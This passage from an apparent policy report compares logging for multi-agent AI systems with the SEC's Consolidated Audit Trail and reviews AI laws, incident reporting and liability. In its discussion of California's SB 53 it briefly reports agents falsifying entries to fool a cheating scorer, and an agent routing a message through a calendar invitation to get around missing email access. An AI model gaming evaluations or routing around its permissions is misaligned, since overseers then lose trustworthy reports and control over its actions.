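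Suppose an investor places an order with a broker, which passes it to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. Both brokers report receiving the order and sending it on, and the exchange reports receiving it and any resulting trade. Each handover between firms is therefore reported by both sides, and a mismatch shows that a report is missing or wrong. Firms also report changes and cancellations.

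Each firm can use its own identifier for the order. The central database links these identifiers into a "daisy chain" and gives the whole chain a single identifier. With the trace identifiers described earlier, every firm has to pass on the same number. With a daisy chain, C could have kept using T2 and T3 for the pump order, as long as the supplier reported that both began with messages marked T1.

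Firms must report each day's orders by 8 a.m. the next day. The operator points out errors by noon, and firms have until the third morning to correct them. Regulators can see raw data on the second morning and corrected, linked records on the sixth. So after another flash crash, investigators could have linked records within about a week, though they might still need months to establish the causes.

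Investigators also need accurate clocks to put events in order. According to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*, brokers' clocks must stay within 50 milliseconds of the time kept by NIST, the US standards institute, and exchanges' clocks within 100 microseconds. If two brokers' clocks can each be 50 milliseconds fast or slow, a reviewer can be sure which of two events came first only if their recorded times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. SEC commissioner Stein warned that, with clocks out by as much as 50 milliseconds, regulators could work out the sequence of only 8 per cent of unrelated share trades, Markets Media reports.

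Related events are easier to sequence. A broker can't pass on an order before receiving it, and C's quote must come after B's request, whatever their clocks show. Most agents also take seconds or minutes per step, so clocks accurate to a second would probably settle many of the questions that METR's estimated times left open.

### Disputes over money and personal data

The SEC expected the database to receive 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but in 2024 it received 154 trillion, more than ten times as many. The SEC also estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some rules on storage and linking, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* reports that building the system had cost $518 million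 by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate.

Dividing the 2026 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives a cost of about $1 per million events. At that rate, storing and linking the 7.3 million actions of the example company's agents would cost about $7 a year. However, this leaves out what firms spend preparing their reports, and an order takes up far less space than a long message. A regulator planning a similar system for agents could also badly misjudge the volume, since nobody has a good count of agents' messages today.

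The exchanges and FINRA paid for the system at first. In 2023, the SEC let them pass the full cost to brokers, and a trade association and the broker Citadel Securities sued. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025), the court objected that the exchanges could shift the whole cost to brokers while keeping control of the system, and that the SEC had relied on outdated analysis. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The SEC approved it on March 16, 2026, and opponents went to court again eight days later.

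On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the system and fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC still considers the database necessary but thinks shared control by 29 owners has made it difficult to run. The industry and its customers would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which are likely to pass them on.

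The original plan also called for customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the requirement for Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and for the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete these details from their files. The database still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name. Peirce (2026) calls the system "troubled and troubling" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* and wants the SEC to reconsider its approach to financial surveillance more broadly.

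### What agents could borrow

Compulsory reporting, unlike better formats, would stop the supplier in the pump order from keeping its record of the quote to itself, so a reviewer could compare it with the buyer's. Replacing names with codes would also work for agents' conversations, though it would protect people less, because finding every personal detail in a million negotiations is much harder than deleting a column of names from a table of orders.

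Fixed message formats are harder to adopt for AI agents. A share order has a field for the highest price the buyer will pay, so no broker has to paraphrase it. A's instruction to B was a sentence, and its wording was at fault. Even the CAT accepts data in several formats, and the SEC complains that converting them uses computing power and makes the data harder to interpret.

Regulators also know who takes part in securities markets, because brokers must register and can lose their registration. Most agents on the open internet face no equivalent requirement, though China may be moving toward one. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) mentions a guide from China's internet regulator that calls for a central register of agents, where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certification. Registering the companies that deploy agents would probably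 be easier, since many subagents exist for only a few minutes.

A central database of agents' conversations would intrude on privacy far more than the CAT does. Firms could instead keep the text and report only identifiers, times and fingerprints of the messages. A regulator investigating the pump order would then learn that the shipping firm held a relevant record, and could ask for it.

### What the AI laws require

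The main AI laws in the EU and the US don't create anything like the CAT. The table shows the duties they impose as of December 2026.

| Law | Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Build systems that log events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
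| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Developers of frontier models | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits | Large frontier developers | 2028 |

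The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

None of these duties covers the pump order. Buying pumps isn't a high-risk use under the EU Act, and the three state laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to every company that uses an agent.

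Suppose instead that an employer's agent asks a recruitment agency's agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Article 12 then requires automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. But it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't require a common identifier or a record of who delegated what to whom.

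Articles 19 and 26 apply only to the logs each company controls. If one provider sells an orchestrator and its subagents as a single system, the log should cover at least the important exchanges between them. If the agents belong to different systems at different firms, each firm can comply by keeping its own half of the conversation, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine the two halves. Article 21 lets an authority demand the logs that a provider controls, but the Act gives the other firm no such right.

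Six months would have been long enough for the 2026 incidents described earlier, since the operators noticed all of them within about three months. It may be too short for a commercial dispute. By comparison, the CAT's operators must keep most data for three years. Data protection law can also affect how long a company may keep logs.

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure. When several firms' agents were involved,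 a provider may know about the harm but be unable to judge whether its own agent contributed, because it lacks the other firms' records.

Under the same article, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This would help investigators who need to rerun a task with the original model (see *Finding which agent caused an outcome*). Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

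California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to have caused any of these. It might still count under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified entries to fool a scorer that they believed would check for cheating. But the developer must first decide whether the attack qualifies, using transcripts that only it holds.

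Definitions of incidents can also exclude failures in which every agent stays within its permissions. In a response to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent works out employees' salaries from documents it is allowed to read. US security guidance defines incidents as events "without lawful authority", so it may not cover either case or the pump order. A reporting duty based on that definition would miss many failures between agents.

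The Illinois audits could reveal poor record-keeping before an incident, which incident reports can't do. But the audits will cover only large developers, so a bank could run thousands of agents without being subject to one.

### When nobody runs the orchestration layer

The Singapore Consensus comes closer to addressing exchanges between firms, though it has no legal force. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. Developers should build logs that include tool calls, results and reasoning, and should let users inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.

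Bengio and colleagues also assign responsibility for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations to "whoever operates the orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents. In the pump order, the buyer runs the orchestrator for A and B, so the buyer should keep their records together. But nobody coordinates B and C, which message each other directly. The operator of a marketplace could take on the job if they met there, but nobody is responsible under this principle if they met on the open internet.

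The buyer would be a sensible default, because it started the task, holds the first record and can set conditions before ordering. But it can't compel the shipping firm, which it may never have heard of. A model provider isn't a good alternative, since A and C may use models from different companies.

A more workable rule would require each firm to keep the identifier it received, the one it sent and its record of the exchange. This would work like the CAT's daisy chain, but without a central database. A reviewer would have to follow the links from one firm to the next and would be stuck at the first firm that refused to answer, so some authority would still need the power to compel an answer. Reid and colleagues identify coordination gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but don't recommend particular policies.

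Article 12 requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tamper-evidence, and a log can comply without showing which other firm's agent influenced a decision. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate what the EU requires when they write that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

### How much the law should prescribe

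Srikumar and Nguyen argue for a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. The format would include privacy rules from the start, such as who may read the logs and how long firms keep them. They don't say whether the law should compel firms to use it.

They also propose that companies log less when the stakes are low. They cite network security, where engineers may record only one packet in a thousand. Sampling can reveal patterns in traffic but would miss almost every individual payment, so companies still need a complete index of payments and delegations.

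Anthropic prefers open standards that developers adopt voluntarily. In its response to NIST, it argues that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. This concern is reasonable, since a format that assumes every message is text wouldn't suit agents that exchange caches. Anthropic also argues that market incentives broadly favour security, because large companies and regulated industries demand safeguards before they use agents for sensitive work. But these incentives mainly help paying customers. The pump buyer can demand good logs from the company that sells it A, but it has no such influence over the firm that runs D.

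In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic argues more narrowly that it is too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction, such as having a person approve every action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who have had 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5 per cent. They seem to rely more on watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. These findings come mostly from software development, where people can test the result before using it, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that can spend $14,000 in one step.

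Anthropic's argument counts against compulsory approvals more than against compulsory records. People can't step in effectively unless they can see what the agent is doing, and Anthropic itself lists audit logs among the established practices that companies should draw on. A common identifier might also help Anthropic's own research, since the company can't reliably link requests made to its public API.

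A short compulsory list would avoid much of the risk of locking in a design. For any action that commits money or involves another firm's agent, the law could require a record of:

- the acting agent and its principal;
- the identifiers received and sent;
- the limits that applied;
- any approval.

Standards bodies could decide how to encode these, and the drafts submitted to the IETF already cover much of the list. Enforcement would be harder than for the CAT, because regulators already supervise brokers and exchanges but have no list of companies that use agents. Regulators could start with sectors they already supervise, such as banking and insurance.

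### Investigators with legal powers

A legal right of access would let an investigator choose which evidence to examine, instead of accepting a company's selection as METR initially had to. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed an AI equivalent of the US agency that investigates air crashes, but no federal law has created one.

The EU has gone further for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It could use these powers after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the powers concern a provider's compliance and risks across the EU, so they wouldn't help the pump buyer get D's message.

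Investigators with such powers are best suited to rare and serious incidents. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol was worth an estimated $400,000, so 20 investigations a year on that scale would cost $8 million before salaries. Smaller disputes, such as one over a $4,000 overspend, don't justify that expense and need records clear enough for the firms or an ordinary court to read.

A company can delete a great deal between an incident and the first legal demand, so an agency would also need the power to order it to preserve its records immediately, along with the models and settings needed for reruns.

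Companies may cooperate more if what they tell investigators can't be used against them. US law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. An agency that investigates AI incidents could have the same rule, but victims would then need another way to obtain the underlying evidence. Without it, they might be unable to prove why an agent harmed them, even if the cause were public.

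### When records help or hurt their keeper

In the pump order, the buyer probably has to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed what they did. The manager's "at most" wouldn't help the buyer much against the supplier, because C never saw it. If B had told C about the limit, the buyer could argue that the supplier knew B lacked authority to agree to $14,000. The best evidence for that might be in the supplier's own log.

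The supplier would then have been better off without that log. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence, but only if the party should have preserved it for current or foreseeable litigation. The most severe penalties also require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company that never logs its agents' messages, or routinely deletes them after a week, may therefore be safer than one that keeps everything, unless another law requires it to keep them.

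An example shows how a different rule could change this. Suppose a company faces 100 claims of $4,000 each. Complete records would clear it in 40 cases and prove it responsible in the other 60, and claimants can't win without those records.

| What the court assumes if records are missing | Cost with records | Cost without records |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant hasn't proved the case | $240,000 | $0 |
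| The company was responsible | $240,000 | $400,000 |

The company saves $240,000 by keeping nothing under the first rule. Under the second, it saves $160,000 by keeping complete records, far more than they cost to store. The second rule can be unfair to a company that loses records through no fault of its own, so a court should let that company prove its case in other ways.

The EU is introducing a limited version of the second rule. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A company without logs of its agents' conduct may find it difficult to prove that its product was not defective.

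However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harm such as injury, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data. The directive wouldn't help the pump buyer, which is a company, or the air traveller, who lost only money on an unwanted ticket. Both would have to rely on their contracts and on whatever records the other firms had chosen to keep.
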